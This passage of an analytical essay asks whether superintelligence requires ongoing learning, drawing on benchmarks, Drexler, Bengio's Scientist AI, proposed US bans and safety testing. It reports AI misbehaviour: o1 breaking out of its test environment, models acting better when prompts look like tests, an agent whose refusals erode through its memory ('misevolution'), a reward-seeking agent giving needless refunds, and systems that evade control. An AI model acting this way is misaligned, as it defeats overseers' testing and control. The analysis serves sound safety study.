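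Whether Astra learns more efficiently than people depends on what we count. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats efficiency in actions as efficiency in learning, but a player can also save actions by planning better once it understands the game. The measure also leaves out thinking, since it counts only moves. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. The foundation designed the games to take people about 20 minutes at most. At $30 an hour, that would cost $10 per game, making people more than 30 times as cost-efficient as Astra.

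Astra may also have had relevant practice. The foundation believes developers' training data covered its two earlier benchmarks, deliberately or by accident. When it gave Gemini 3 colored puzzles written only as numbers, the model correctly translated the numbers into colors, although the prompt didn't explain the code. The foundation made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 quite different from the public ones to reduce this problem. But if a developer had trained a model on thousands of similar games, some of the learning the test is supposed to measure would have happened beforehand.

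Even a perfect score doesn't show superintelligence. The formula gives only a small bonus for beating the reference human on a level and caps the total at 100%, so a system that learned slightly faster than people could get the same score as one that learned a hundred times faster. ASCII.jp reports that ARC Prize doesn't regard a saturated benchmark as proof of AGI, since the games are small, closed worlds.

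### Forgetting the game afterwards

Results on ARC-AGI-3 show that keeping some kind of state is very valuable while learning. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% when the test software discarded its reasoning after each move, and 38.3% when the software kept the reasoning and summarized older material. A player that keeps forgetting why it made its last move will find it hard to work out the rules. The comparison changed two settings, so we can't say how much each contributed.

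This kind of learning doesn't satisfy the updating condition, which requires a lasting change. ARC-AGI-3 scores only a player's first attempt at each game, so a model could forget everything between games and still get 100%. In the test with two identical copies, a copy of Astra that played a game on Monday would do no better at it on Thursday than a copy that had stayed switched off, unless something besides the context carried over. The foundation could add such a test to the benchmark and give points to players that need fewer actions the second time.

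If temporary changes counted, Astra would pass, but so would every chatbot. Requiring changes to the weights instead wouldn't help. In the foundation's 2024 competition on ARC-AGI-1, the best results came from test-time training, in which a program adjusts a model's weights while it works on a puzzle. If the program restores the original weights before the next puzzle, the model retains nothing it learned.

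Chollet's definition doesn't clearly require lasting change either. A system that could master any game in five minutes, but forgot it every night, would still acquire skills extremely efficiently. Forgetting would hardly matter for games, because the system could relearn one in five minutes each morning. But it could never learn a skill that takes a thousand hours, such as diagnosing rare diseases. ARC-AGI-3, whose games take 20 minutes, can't test whether a system could learn such a skill, so the case for the updating condition is strongest for tasks that the benchmark leaves out.

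Yuan and Chua propose a more demanding kind of learning. In their account of "situation perception", an agent predicts what an action will do, compares the prediction with what happens, and uses the error to revise its parameters for memory, prediction and action. Read literally, this means changing the weights after every surprise, although they describe their equations as a scaffold that developers could implement in different ways. They argue that a system with prediction and memory but no active learning would be an inert oracle rather than an autonomous agent. That may be true, but an oracle that answered every question better than the best experts would still be superintelligent by most performance-based definitions.

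In one of Yuan and Chua's tests, an agent has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game without a manual. For example, it might learn that water is dangerous on one level, then have to revise that belief when water is safe on another. GPT-6 Astra can already do something very similar, and nobody has reported that its weights change while it plays.

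## The case that a fixed system can qualify

Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence is "noncommittal about how the superintelligence is implemented", as he wrote in a passage that Erler and Müller quote. It also leaves open whether the machine has conscious experiences. A system that meets the definition is superintelligent whether or not it keeps learning.

Morris and colleagues similarly propose defining AGI by a system's capabilities rather than the processes behind them. They therefore don't require an AGI to think the way people do or to be conscious. In much the same way, we judge whether someone speaks Finnish by talking to them, regardless of how they learned it. Testers can also apply this principle to a machine whose inner workings nobody understands.

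Learning still matters under this principle, because it is a capability too. Morris and colleagues include learning new skills among the tasks that a general system should handle. A system that keeps nothing between sessions would fail any task that depends on something it learned in an earlier session. Unlike failing a required condition, this wouldn't necessarily disqualify the system. If a definition requires success at 95% of tasks, a system can fail every task that depends on remembering earlier sessions and still qualify if those tasks make up 3% of the total, but not if they make up 10%. A definition based purely on capability may therefore implicitly require lasting memory, depending on which tasks it includes.

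### Learning and agency are separate questions

The updating condition requires a system to be an agent and to change lastingly, so there are two ways to reject it. One is to argue that a superintelligence needn't learn while people use it, and the other is to argue that it needn't be an agent. People often treat these as a single claim, but a system can have either property without the other:

| | Agent | Not an agent |
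|---|---|---|
| Changes lastingly in use | a software-repairing agent that keeps notes | a weather model that retrains every night on new measurements |
| Fixed in use | a chess program that starts every game in the same state | a translation program that turns one text into another |

The weather model isn't an agent because its forecasts don't affect the weather it measures next. The chess program is an agent, since each of its moves affects the position it faces next, but it learns nothing from playing a thousand games.

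### An expert who can't form memories

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler points out that we call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. The two usually go together in people, but Drexler imagines a brilliant scientist who can no longer form long-term memories. We would still recognize the scientist's intelligence from the problems they solve.

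The example is convincing for problems that take an afternoon but less so for a two-year study, because the scientist would wake up every morning having forgotten the previous day's results. They could keep notes, but after a year, reading them might take all day.

AI developers routinely separate learning from competence, since they normally keep a model frozen after release. Machines can also learn from records of what others did, or acquire a skill by downloading it. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler writes that a frozen model "performs without modifying itself" and that developers can keep this pattern wherever it is useful.

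However, Drexler objects that Good's and Bostrom's definitions describe only adult competence and so leave out what we mean when we call a child intelligent. He also warns against equating even a complete range of superhuman AI services with "superintelligence" as people usually imagine it. His argument shows that a machine can have competence without ongoing learning, but it doesn't settle whether "superintelligence" should refer to the competence or the learning.

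### Services instead of a single agent

Drexler argues against the need for an agent by proposing a model called Comprehensive AI Services, in which many separate systems each do a particular kind of work, such as translating documents, designing aircraft or proving theorems. One service develops new services, so the collection can eventually cover any task that people want done.

Suppose a hospital wants a system that can read a new kind of scan. It gives its requirements to a development service, which collects examples, then designs, trains, tests and delivers a model. The model stays the same while doctors use it. The service uses the doctors' corrections to build a new version every few months, so the scan reading improves without any model modifying itself.

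The same model changes Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. Good imagined a machine that designs better machines. Drexler agrees that AI could speed up its own development enormously, but he thinks the improvement would happen across all of research and development. That work consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as inventing training methods, writing benchmarks and designing chips, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. The research could produce an agent that rewrites itself, but it wouldn't need one.

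Centralized learning also has a large practical advantage. Drexler mentions that developers of self-driving cars can collect millions of miles of experience a day. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would need 250 years to cover three million miles. A car that learned only from its own trips would take far longer to encounter a rare hazard, such as a horse on a motorway.

One objection is that some work can't be divided up like this. Running a company requires somebody to weigh legal, financial and personal considerations against one another, and a service that could do this well might already be the general agent that Drexler wants to avoid. AI is also less specialized than his hospital-style services would suggest, since the same language model can translate, write software and discuss a medical scan. In his later essay, Drexler replies that developers increasingly combine models into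 larger systems in which each has a limited role. He compares this to a space program, which can reach the Moon even though no single person understands the whole spacecraft. Some teams propose plans, managers choose among them and other teams carry them out.

Even if Drexler is right, his model supports only one of the two claims. The collection of services needn't be an agent, but it isn't fixed, because it keeps developing new services. Drexler equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. In his model, the learning happens in the process that develops the services rather than in the services themselves.

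### A scientist that only predicts

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system that would answer scientific questions without being an agent. Its world model generates theories that could explain the available data and weights each by how well it fits the data and how simple it is. Its inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories.

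For example, suppose theory A has a weight of 70% and implies a 90% chance that a new compound lowers blood pressure. Theory B has a weight of 30% and implies a 20% chance. The answer is then (0.7 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.2) = 69%.

Bengio and colleagues think an AI is dangerous in the way they fear only if it has intelligence, goals, and affordances, meaning ways of acting on the world. Their proposed Scientist AI would have the intelligence, but it could only give probabilities, and its training is meant to leave it with no preference about how the world turns out. It would also keep no memory from one question to the next, so asking the same question twice would give the same answer.

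Such a system could still help with experiments by looking for one whose result is likely to distinguish between theories, such as testing the compound on patients. People would run the experiment, and the result would change the weights. If the compound works, the weight of theory A rises from 70% to 0.63 / 0.69, or about 91%. Scientist AI isn't an agent, and answering a question doesn't change it, but it isn't an example of a superintelligence that never learns because it changes as evidence comes in.

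Even a system that only makes predictions can influence the world. If customers believe a forecast that their bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. If they believe a forecast that it is safe, it survives. Either forecast would be accurate, so a system that could choose between them would have some power over the outcome. Bengio and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, asking how likely the bank is to fail if nobody sees the forecast. They also acknowledge that people could turn Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its answers and new observations into the next question they ask it.

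*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, 2026), published in July 2026, gives a mathematical argument for the safety of this approach. LawZero, the nonprofit developing Scientist AI, announced the work in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). According to the paper, a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which nothing in its training directly encourages. The paper proves that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that is too harmful even when used with safeguards. The proof depends on assumptions about how training proceeds and how rare dangerous predictors are, and people could still make the predictor part of an agent.

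The proof is about safety, so it doesn't show that such a predictor would outperform the best human experts. On July 27, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA, which it expects to be essential for training and evaluating core components at scale. Scientist AI is therefore still a research program, and nobody can yet compare it with the best agents.

If it succeeds, whether it counts as superintelligent will depend partly on what it means to perform a task. A predictor can't run a company, but it can estimate how each available decision would turn out, and a person can act on the estimates. Under the definition of cognitive tasks that includes telling someone how to do physical work, a machine that can't lift a scalpel can still qualify by giving a surgeon excellent instructions. It would be odd to apply a stricter standard to running a company because the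 machine can't sign a contract.

### Why tools might become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that tool AIs will lose to agents. He discusses an earlier proposal by Holden Karnofsky, who used Google Maps as his model of a safe "tool". Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car.

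Gwern's first argument is economic. A tool has to wait for a person to approve and carry out its suggestions. If the person takes up half the time for each decision, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed. People also make mistakes. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of chess programs, the humans originally chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 their errors were increasingly deciding the games.

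His second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent. An agent can always behave like a tool by only giving answers, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. It can also be better, because it can choose what to learn from. A robot arm moving at random hardly ever grips an object, so a tool trained on records of those movements would have almost no successes to learn from. An agent can try a movement, see how close it came and improve. AlphaGo first learned from records of human games, but it became superhuman only by playing against itself.

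These arguments are strong reasons to expect agents, but they don't show that a superintelligence has to be an agent. Gwern compares tools with agents, but superintelligence is defined by comparison with people. Even if agents are better than tools, both could be far better than any human.

Many of the actions Gwern describes also take place before anyone uses the system. AlphaGo had to play against itself during training, but its developers could then freeze it. Other actions take place within a single calculation, as when a network selects which parts of a picture to examine closely. A translation program can make similar selections without acting on the world in any ordinary sense. Gwern's argument works best against a tool that has to learn everything from a fixed dataset. Scientist AI could avoid some of this limitation by proposing experiments, though people would still have to run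 them.

The economic argument is about what companies will choose to build, and it has held up well so far. *Aren't AIs just tools?* reports that AI companies are deliberately making their systems more agentic because users want this. It also argues that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, citing OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Even a well-behaved tool might lead people to build an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that if someone asks a tool for the best plan, that plan may be to put the AI itself in charge. The person could reject the plan, but a competitor might still follow it.

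Speed is the one economic consideration that can also affect whether a system meets a definition. Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to do in about a year what would take a large group of experts ten. Suppose a project involves 10,000 decisions, each depending on the one before, and a person needs 15 minutes to review each. The reviews alone would take 2,500 hours, more than a normal working year, so a tool that gave perfect advice could still be too slow because of the people using it. If the decisions were independent, ten reviewers could finish in about six weeks.

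### The frozen copy

To examine the need for learning separately, we can imagine a superintelligent agent that learns continually. Genewein and colleagues note that engineers can copy a digital system's memory as perfectly as its code, so a copy can start with everything the original has learned. Suppose engineers make such a copy, freeze its weights, notes and tools, and clear its context after every task. They then give the copy and the original the same work.

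On the first day, the original and the copy perform equally well. If a definition is based only on present performance, either both are superintelligent or neither is. Someone who wants to exclude the copy could reply that only the original can learn, even on a day when it doesn't need to. That position is coherent, but it means that superintelligence requires the ability to learn as well as the ability to do the work.

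For the copy to perform equally well, the engineers must also wait until the end of each task to clear its context. If they cleared it every night, the copy would have the same trouble with long projects as Drexler's scientist. A system that is frozen between tasks has to learn more during each task as the tasks get longer.

Like the frozen system that had learned every job, the copy gradually goes out of date. In a statement quoted by Clark in the newsletter Import AI, the start-up Noeri complains that most current AI is "trained once and then frozen" while the world keeps moving. The problem is real, though Noeri has a commercial interest in raising it because it is developing AI that learns continually.

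How soon the copy stops qualifying depends on how fast the world changes. Suppose it can do every task on the first day, and each month 1% of the tasks it can still do become impossible for it. It can do 95.1% of them after five months and 94.1% after six, so under a 95% rule it stops qualifying during the sixth month. If the 1% loss happened each year instead, it would qualify for at least five years.

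A frozen copy of a learning system can fall behind the original and still outperform people. A chess program saved in 2020 is weaker than later versions, but no human can beat it. The frozen copy might similarly remain far better than any mathematician for decades, because old theorems stay true. It would do worse as a doctor, because any physician who had heard of two drugs introduced after the freeze could choose between them better than it could.

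We could fix some of this by giving the copy an up-to-date library. According to Genewein and colleagues, present language models can take in several books in seconds, so the copy could read about the new drugs before seeing each patient. This works as long as everything it needs fits into its context. If a field produces ten million words of essential new material a year and the context holds fifty million, the copy will have to leave things out after five years. Somebody also has to maintain the library, so even this arrangement needs a learner.

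The thought experiment shows that a system can meet a performance-based definition at a particular time without being able to learn anything lasting. It doesn't show that the system will still qualify years later. It also doesn't show that anyone could build one without a long process of learning, because the copy got all its abilities from a learner.

### Where the learning took place in 2026

AI's solutions to open problems in 2026 could be good evidence that a fixed model can do what no human has done. Genewein and colleagues list several, including a proof about the equations that describe moving fluids and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. However, they don't specify whether the model's weights stayed fixed or what notes it could use.

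The most useful evidence is that GPT-5.5 Pro reproduced the disproof of Erdős's conjecture. Developers normally freeze the models they release, so this one probably didn't change between its eight attempts. If it also carried no notes from one attempt to the next, and its training data didn't include the original disproof, then a fixed model can solve at least one problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 80 years.

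The Riemann proof is harder to interpret because learning could have happened in at least three places. Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis earlier in 2026. If Anthropic used a newer model in the autumn, some of the relevant learning happened while the company was training that model. The project also produced a growing collection of Lean code, which could serve as external memory. Levent Alpöge was learning throughout, and he could remember in November which approaches had failed in October, even if Claude couldn't.

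Saving intermediate results can let a frozen model complete a proof that it would otherwise practically never finish. Suppose a proof needs 20 intermediate results, each building on the previous one, and the model has a 10% chance of proving the next one on each attempt. If it has to start over after every failure, its chance of proving all 20 in a row is one in 10^20. If every result that Lean accepts is saved to a file, the model needs about ten attempts for each, or about 200 in total. It succeeds in the second case because the file changes, while the model stays the same.

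This advantage doesn't require changing the weights, but it does require a reliable way to tell which results are worth keeping. Without Lean, the file would soon contain false results, and the model would build on them. Someone could test how much memory mattered in the Riemann project by giving a saved version of the same model the same computing power and clearing its files at regular intervals.

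### The model, the team or the laboratory

As with the weather-station agent, whether an AI system learns depends on where we draw its boundary:

| Unit | What changes | When the change can help |
|---|---|---|
| The released model | nothing, until the developer replaces it | not until the next version |
| The model with its files and tools | notes, code and proved results | within minutes |
| The model, its files and a human partner | all of these, and the person's own knowledge | within minutes |
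| The laboratory | training data, methods and the next model's weights | usually after weeks or months |

In Drexler's account, the laboratory is the natural place to look for learning because it collects experience from many users and uses it to improve its products. But almost every AI company would then meet the updating condition, including one that releases a slightly improved spam filter once a year, while almost no released model would meet it on its own. For most purposes, it is reasonable to apply the condition to the model with its files, because that is what people use.

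Whatever unit we choose, we have to use the same one for both conditions. It would be a mistake to call an AI superintelligent because its model can solve extremely hard problems and its developer learns from experience, since that combines one system's capability with another's learning. If the laboratory is what learns, then the laboratory also has to outperform human experts. But today's laboratories employ many human experts, so a laboratory might outperform a rival research group because it has better scientists, which wouldn't make it an artificial superintelligence.

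A laboratory run entirely by machines would be a better candidate, since both its capability and its learning would be artificial. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automating research and development isn't sufficient to produce a general superintelligence, contrary to the common assumption that it soon would. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less useful once people make it a target. An automated laboratory could improve rapidly at everything it can score while making little progress on work that is hard to score, such as judging which research question matters. It would clearly meet the updating condition, but testers would still have to find out whether it could do virtually everything better than people.

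## What the choice of definition changes in law and safety testing

Of two bills in the US Congress, one counts a system as superintelligent only if it can modify itself, while the other counts a capable enough system even if it never changes. The difference also matters for safety testing, because a test of a fixed system stays informative for much longer than a test of one that keeps changing.

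### A bill that requires self-modification

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in September 2025. To count as an artificial superintelligence under this bill, a system has to meet three requirements together:

- It can work on its own for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad goals.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, including learning.
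- It has the potential to modify its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

This comes close to combining the capability condition with the updating condition, but the third requirement differs from the updating condition in two ways. The note that the weather-station agent wrote itself about tenths of a degree changed the agent lastingly but doesn't help it escape anyone's control. An agent that could rewrite its own safety rules would meet the third requirement even if it had never done so.

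The bill's capability requirement is much weaker than Good's or Bostrom's. A system only has to match people in most domains, which is closer to the usual meaning of AGI. The bill doesn't specify which people, so the standard could be anything from the average adult to the best expert in each field.

This vagueness would do little harm, because the bill would create a testing program in the Department of Energy, not ban superintelligence. The program would help Congress judge whether AI systems could become superintelligent, and would propose ways to prevent or manage that, possibly including nationalization. A developer would have to take part if it trained a system with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, whatever the system could do. Releasing such a system without taking part would cost the developer at least $1 million a day.

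The threshold of 10^26 operations is a good operational definition in that two engineers with the same records would agree on whether a model crosses it. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text, so a model with a trillion weights would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. But developers keep finding ways to train better models with less computation, so a future system could be very dangerous and still fall below the threshold. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new threshold, but Congress would have to approve it.

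Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists two cosponsors, one from each party. The last action it records is the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it.

### A bill with two alternatives

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23 (S. 5493 in the Senate). The bill defines a system as superintelligent if it has either very broad abilities or the ability to disempower humanity.

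Three sources describe the two abilities differently. The earliest is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar. The others are their later press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, and an Associated Press story, Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

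| Description | Broad ability | Dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors' summary, September 3 | can "match or exceed" humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or "can easily be modified" to do so | can disempower humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government |
| Sponsors' press release, September 23 | "exceeds" humans across "most domains" | can "destroy or disempower" humanity, including by "overthrowing" the government |
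| Associated Press, September 23 | exceeds "human cognitive ability" | can plan and carry out humanity's "destruction or disempowerment" |

These differences could change who goes to prison. A system exactly as good as people meets the first wording but not the second. If a model matches people at 30 of 100 kinds of office work, it arguably covers "a broad range" but not "most". Dropping "undermining" also helps, because a few thousand fake accounts can undermine a government without superintelligence. The press release doesn't mention systems that someone could easily modify, but press releases leave out details, and a court would apply the definition in the bill itself.

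The dangerous ability has little to do with general intelligence. A system that was bad at poetry and law would still qualify if it could shut down every power grid in the world and keep them shut down. This definition is reasonable for a law meant to prevent disasters, but it is very hard to test whether a system meets it. Nobody would let a system try to overthrow a government, so testers would have to measure the skills involved, such as hacking and persuasion, and then argue about whether a system with those skills could do it.

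The penalties are much harsher than in the earlier bill. Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company.

### Traits that could lead to superintelligence

The Sanders-Casar bill would also ban systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece opposing the bill, quotes its definition as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and nobody could develop, own, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three others: deceiving humans, modifying its own functions, and giving "uplift"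 to people who design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

This list might matter more in practice than the definition of superintelligence, because systems can qualify under it much more easily. A program that plays poker well has some capacity to deceive humans. Whether a system can "automate" AI research depends on how much of the work it has to do. CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in September. The company meant that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, with people supervising.

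Reason argues that the bill would outlaw AI systems that already exist, because its sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. That is a fair reading of the words. The sponsors might reply that they mean to cover the most advanced current systems, since the bill would also pause work on them. But Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, so he would presumably want to exempt a model that speeds up drug research and also writes good machine-learning code.

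In November, Casar said a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be an important priority for the next Congress. The term usually refers to AI that designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. A shorter bill would still have to define the term, which the existing bill uses once without a definition. According to CityNews, some AI companies apply it whenever AI contributes to improving a model, and others only when AI improves a model fully autonomously. Under the first definition, a code-completion tool would qualify if a programmer at an AI company used it. The *Technical primer* that Britain's AI Security Institute published on November 30 describes the second as the common usage and notes that people still set research priorities. A ban based on the first definition would cover almost every AI company today, and one based on the second might cover none.

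Fortune judged the Sanders-Casar bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Both bills will lapse unless the present Congress passes them before its term ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### The British proposal

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in September that Britain also had a bill to ban superintelligence, associated with the Labour MP Alex Sobel. It has not become law. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a speech in favor of a ban that calls superintelligence "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command". The speaker warned that it could seize control of critical infrastructure and run influence operations. ControlAI, which campaigns for such bans, says it is also working with legislators in other countries.

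This speech describes superintelligence by whether people can control it, though it isn't a legal definition. If a law did the same, a machine that surpassed every scientist would be legal as long as its owners could reliably switch it off. The law might also ban a much less capable program that spread from computer to computer and resisted deletion. Loss of control is close to what most supporters of a ban worry about. But before anyone built a system, a regulator would need to know whether people could control it, and the developer will usually say they can.

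### Four invented systems

We can see how much the US definitions differ by applying them to four invented systems:

- The adviser is a frozen model that answers written questions better than the best human experts in most fields. It can't act by itself, and it keeps nothing from one question to the next.
- The worker is the same model running in a loop, with tools and lasting notes. It can manage a project for months and write new tools for itself.
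- The prover is better than every mathematician at proving theorems and can't do anything else.
- The tinkerer does most cognitive work about as well as an average adult. It can work alone for months and rewrite any of its own code, including the limits that its developer set.

The table assumes that the prover and the tinkerer aren't capable of disempowering humanity.

| System | S. 2938 | Ban Act, September 3 wording | Ban Act, September 23 wording | Ban Act, precursor list |
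|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | only because someone could easily modify it | yes | yes | probably |
| Worker | probably | yes | yes | yes |
| Prover | no | probably not | no | doubtful |
| Tinkerer | yes, if "human" means an average adult | yes, if "human" means an average adult | no | yes |

S. 2938 may classify the tinkerer as superintelligent, even though it is no better than an average person at anything, and exclude a machine that could prove the Riemann hypothesis. This is wrong if superintelligence means far exceeding human ability. It makes more sense if the purpose is to identify systems that might escape control, since a tireless agent that can delete its own restrictions is worrying even at average ability. The legislators might have avoided the problem by calling such systems "uncontrolled AI".

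The prover could fall under the legal definitions by accident. A lawyer might argue that algebra, geometry and number theory are already "a broad range of domains or tasks". Testers face the same problem when they decide how finely to divide mathematics. The prover might also find a practical way to multiply matrices faster. Matrix multiplication takes up most of the computing time in neural networks, so this could greatly accelerate AI research, one of the listed precursor traits.

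### How easily a frozen model becomes an agent

Under S. 2938, the adviser probably counts as superintelligent on the day its developer finishes training it, even though its weights never change again. The bill's definition covers AI that "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit" all three characteristics. By itself, the adviser has only the second, because it neither works autonomously nor changes itself. But a programmer could turn it into the worker by adding a program that runs it in a loop, lets it use a computer and gives it a file for notes. In Xu's experiment with agents that rewrote their own harness, the program they started with was only 49 lines long. If the model can also edit the added program, the result has some potential to get around human control.

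Legislators have a good reason to include such a clause. Without it, one company could sell the frozen model and another could sell the loop, and neither product would count as a superintelligence. But the clause also removes most of the legal difference between a fixed system and one that learns. A developer who built an adviser with no memory because it seemed safer would gain nothing under this definition.

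What counts as "easily" also depends on who modifies the system. If the developer keeps the weights secret and limits customers to a few questions a day, customers would find it very hard to build the worker, while the developer's engineers could do it in an afternoon. A more exact definition could name a person and a budget, such as a skilled programmer who has access to the weights and is given one week and $10,000. Two testers could then hire such a programmer to find out whether the worker can be built within those limits.

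Even without the clause, the adviser might qualify, because the three requirements in S. 2938 concern what the AI "can enable a device or software" to do. The adviser doesn't work autonomously, but it can enable the loop to do so. A judge might reject this reading because it would make the words about modification unnecessary, but a cautious company couldn't rely on a judge doing so.

### The objection that nobody has a test

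Sanders and Casar want to send people to prison for building superintelligence, but there is no agreed test for it. US courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. In 2015, the Supreme Court did this to part of a sentencing law that covered crimes involving a "serious potential risk of physical injury". A law against anything that "could lead to" superintelligence seems no clearer.

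Reason adds that the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Roughly, people act recklessly if they know about a serious risk and take it anyway. If six of ten experts thought a new model was superintelligent, a developer who released it would know that the release carried a serious risk of breaking the law. With a vague definition, companies might therefore avoid a lot of work that legislators never meant to forbid. Supporters of the ban might not mind, since they think companies should stay well short of what it forbids.

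The best reply to the objection is that laws often use standards that experts have to interpret, even though experts sometimes disagree. A doctor has to take reasonable care, which no instrument can measure, so courts ask other doctors what they would have done. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to show that the drug is safe and effective, and the Food and Drug Administration decides how much evidence is enough.

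However, these standards are clearer than they look because courts and agencies have applied them to thousands of cases. A ban on superintelligence would have no such history, and its supporters hope that no case will ever arise. Experts also disagree more about superintelligence than about most medical treatments. In November, some of the most prominent people in AI disagreed about whether a proof showed that superintelligence had already arrived.

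Developers would have much less reason to complain about the definition if they could find out how it applies before taking the risk. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write rules with advice from a scientific board. According to Roll Call, companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public. If the department published its tests, companies could run them too. The tests would then matter more than the word "superintelligence", and the department could revise them as AI improved without Congress having to rewrite the definition.

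The sponsors say the prison terms they propose are similar to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Rules about nuclear weapons are easier to write because the key ingredients are physical. International inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a bomb, and they can weigh it. The closest equivalent for AI is the number of operations used in training, which is easy to count but a much less reliable sign of danger.

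### Superintelligence as a name for all AI

The meaning of "superintelligence" became less clear on September 22, 2026, the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that US government documents would now use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", saying that "artificial" makes it "sound fake". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* concluded from his remarks that he didn't know "superintelligence" already had a specific meaning.

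In this usage, a spam filter is a super intelligence. The change wouldn't affect a bill that defines the word, because courts follow the bill's definition rather than everyday usage. But it could confuse the public debate. When Trump said in the same speech, "We will only encourage superintelligence," he might have meant AI in general, the machines that Sanders and Casar want to ban, or both. Someone who learned the word from government documents might think the bill would outlaw all AI. Surveys, contracts and treaties about superintelligence should therefore always define it.

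### Testing a system before and after it changes

Researchers use "alignment" to mean making an AI system act as its developers or users intend. Whether a system changes after release matters a great deal for alignment, because a safety test gives direct evidence only about the system as it was when tested.

Suppose testers give a frozen model 3,000 randomly chosen requests of the kind it will receive in use, and it does nothing harmful. If its true rate of harmful answers were 0.1% or more, the chance of seeing none in the test would be at most 5%, so the testers can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.1%. The result still applies a year later if the weights are identical to those tested, which anyone can check, and users still ask similar questions.

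The test has limits even for a frozen model. Users may ask things that the testers never thought of, and the model might behave better when a prompt looks like a test. If just under 0.1% of its answers are harmful, a billion requests could produce nearly a million harmful answers. But a frozen model doesn't change in ways that make these problems worse, and when testers find a new failure, they can reproduce it.

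An agent with lasting memory has all of these problems and can also become less safe by itself. The 3,000 requests tested the agent with the notes it had that morning. After a month of work, it may have thousands of new notes, each of which can affect what it does. Checking that the weights are identical would not detect the new notes, so the check would also have to cover notes, code and tools. This would still show only that the agent had changed, not whether it had become more dangerous.

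### An agent that became less willing to refuse

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this kind of drift "misevolution". They looked for it in agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow, which are nearly the same places where a change of state can last.

One experiment tested how a coding agent responded to requests to write malicious software, before and after it built up a memory of its own work on ordinary programming problems. The agent refused about 99% of these requests before it had any memories, but only about 54% afterwards. The share for which it produced harmful code rose from under 1% to about 21%. Nobody had tried to corrupt the agent, and its weights stayed the same throughout.

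One plausible explanation is that the memories contained many examples of the agent doing what someone asked and hardly any of it refusing. A model that reads these examples before each task may continue the pattern. Alternatively, any long text in the context might have weakened the agent's refusals. We could distinguish these explanations by giving a second copy of the agent irrelevant text of the same length, and a third copy memories that include some refusals. If only the third copy kept refusing, developers could partly fix the problem with little effort by including refusals in the memories.

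An agent's behavior can also drift because of what people reward. The paper describes a customer-service agent that learns customers give high ratings after refunds and starts offering unnecessary ones. No single refund looks like a safety failure, and the customers are happy. The company would notice the problem in its accounts before a test of malicious requests revealed it.

A drop of 45 points is worrying. It shows that an agent can become much less safe through ordinary use, but it comes from one agent design and one set of requests, so we can't tell how often this happens. Other agents might stay the same or become safer, for example by remembering a mistake and avoiding it. Tablan and colleagues measured only whether their banking agents completed tasks correctly, so we don't know whether the growing memories made those agents easier to misuse.

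### What repeated tests can establish

The obvious response to drift is to retest the agent at regular intervals. This would work well for a change as large as the one Shao and colleagues found. With 100 malicious requests, testers would expect the agent to fail to refuse about one before the change and 46 after it, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

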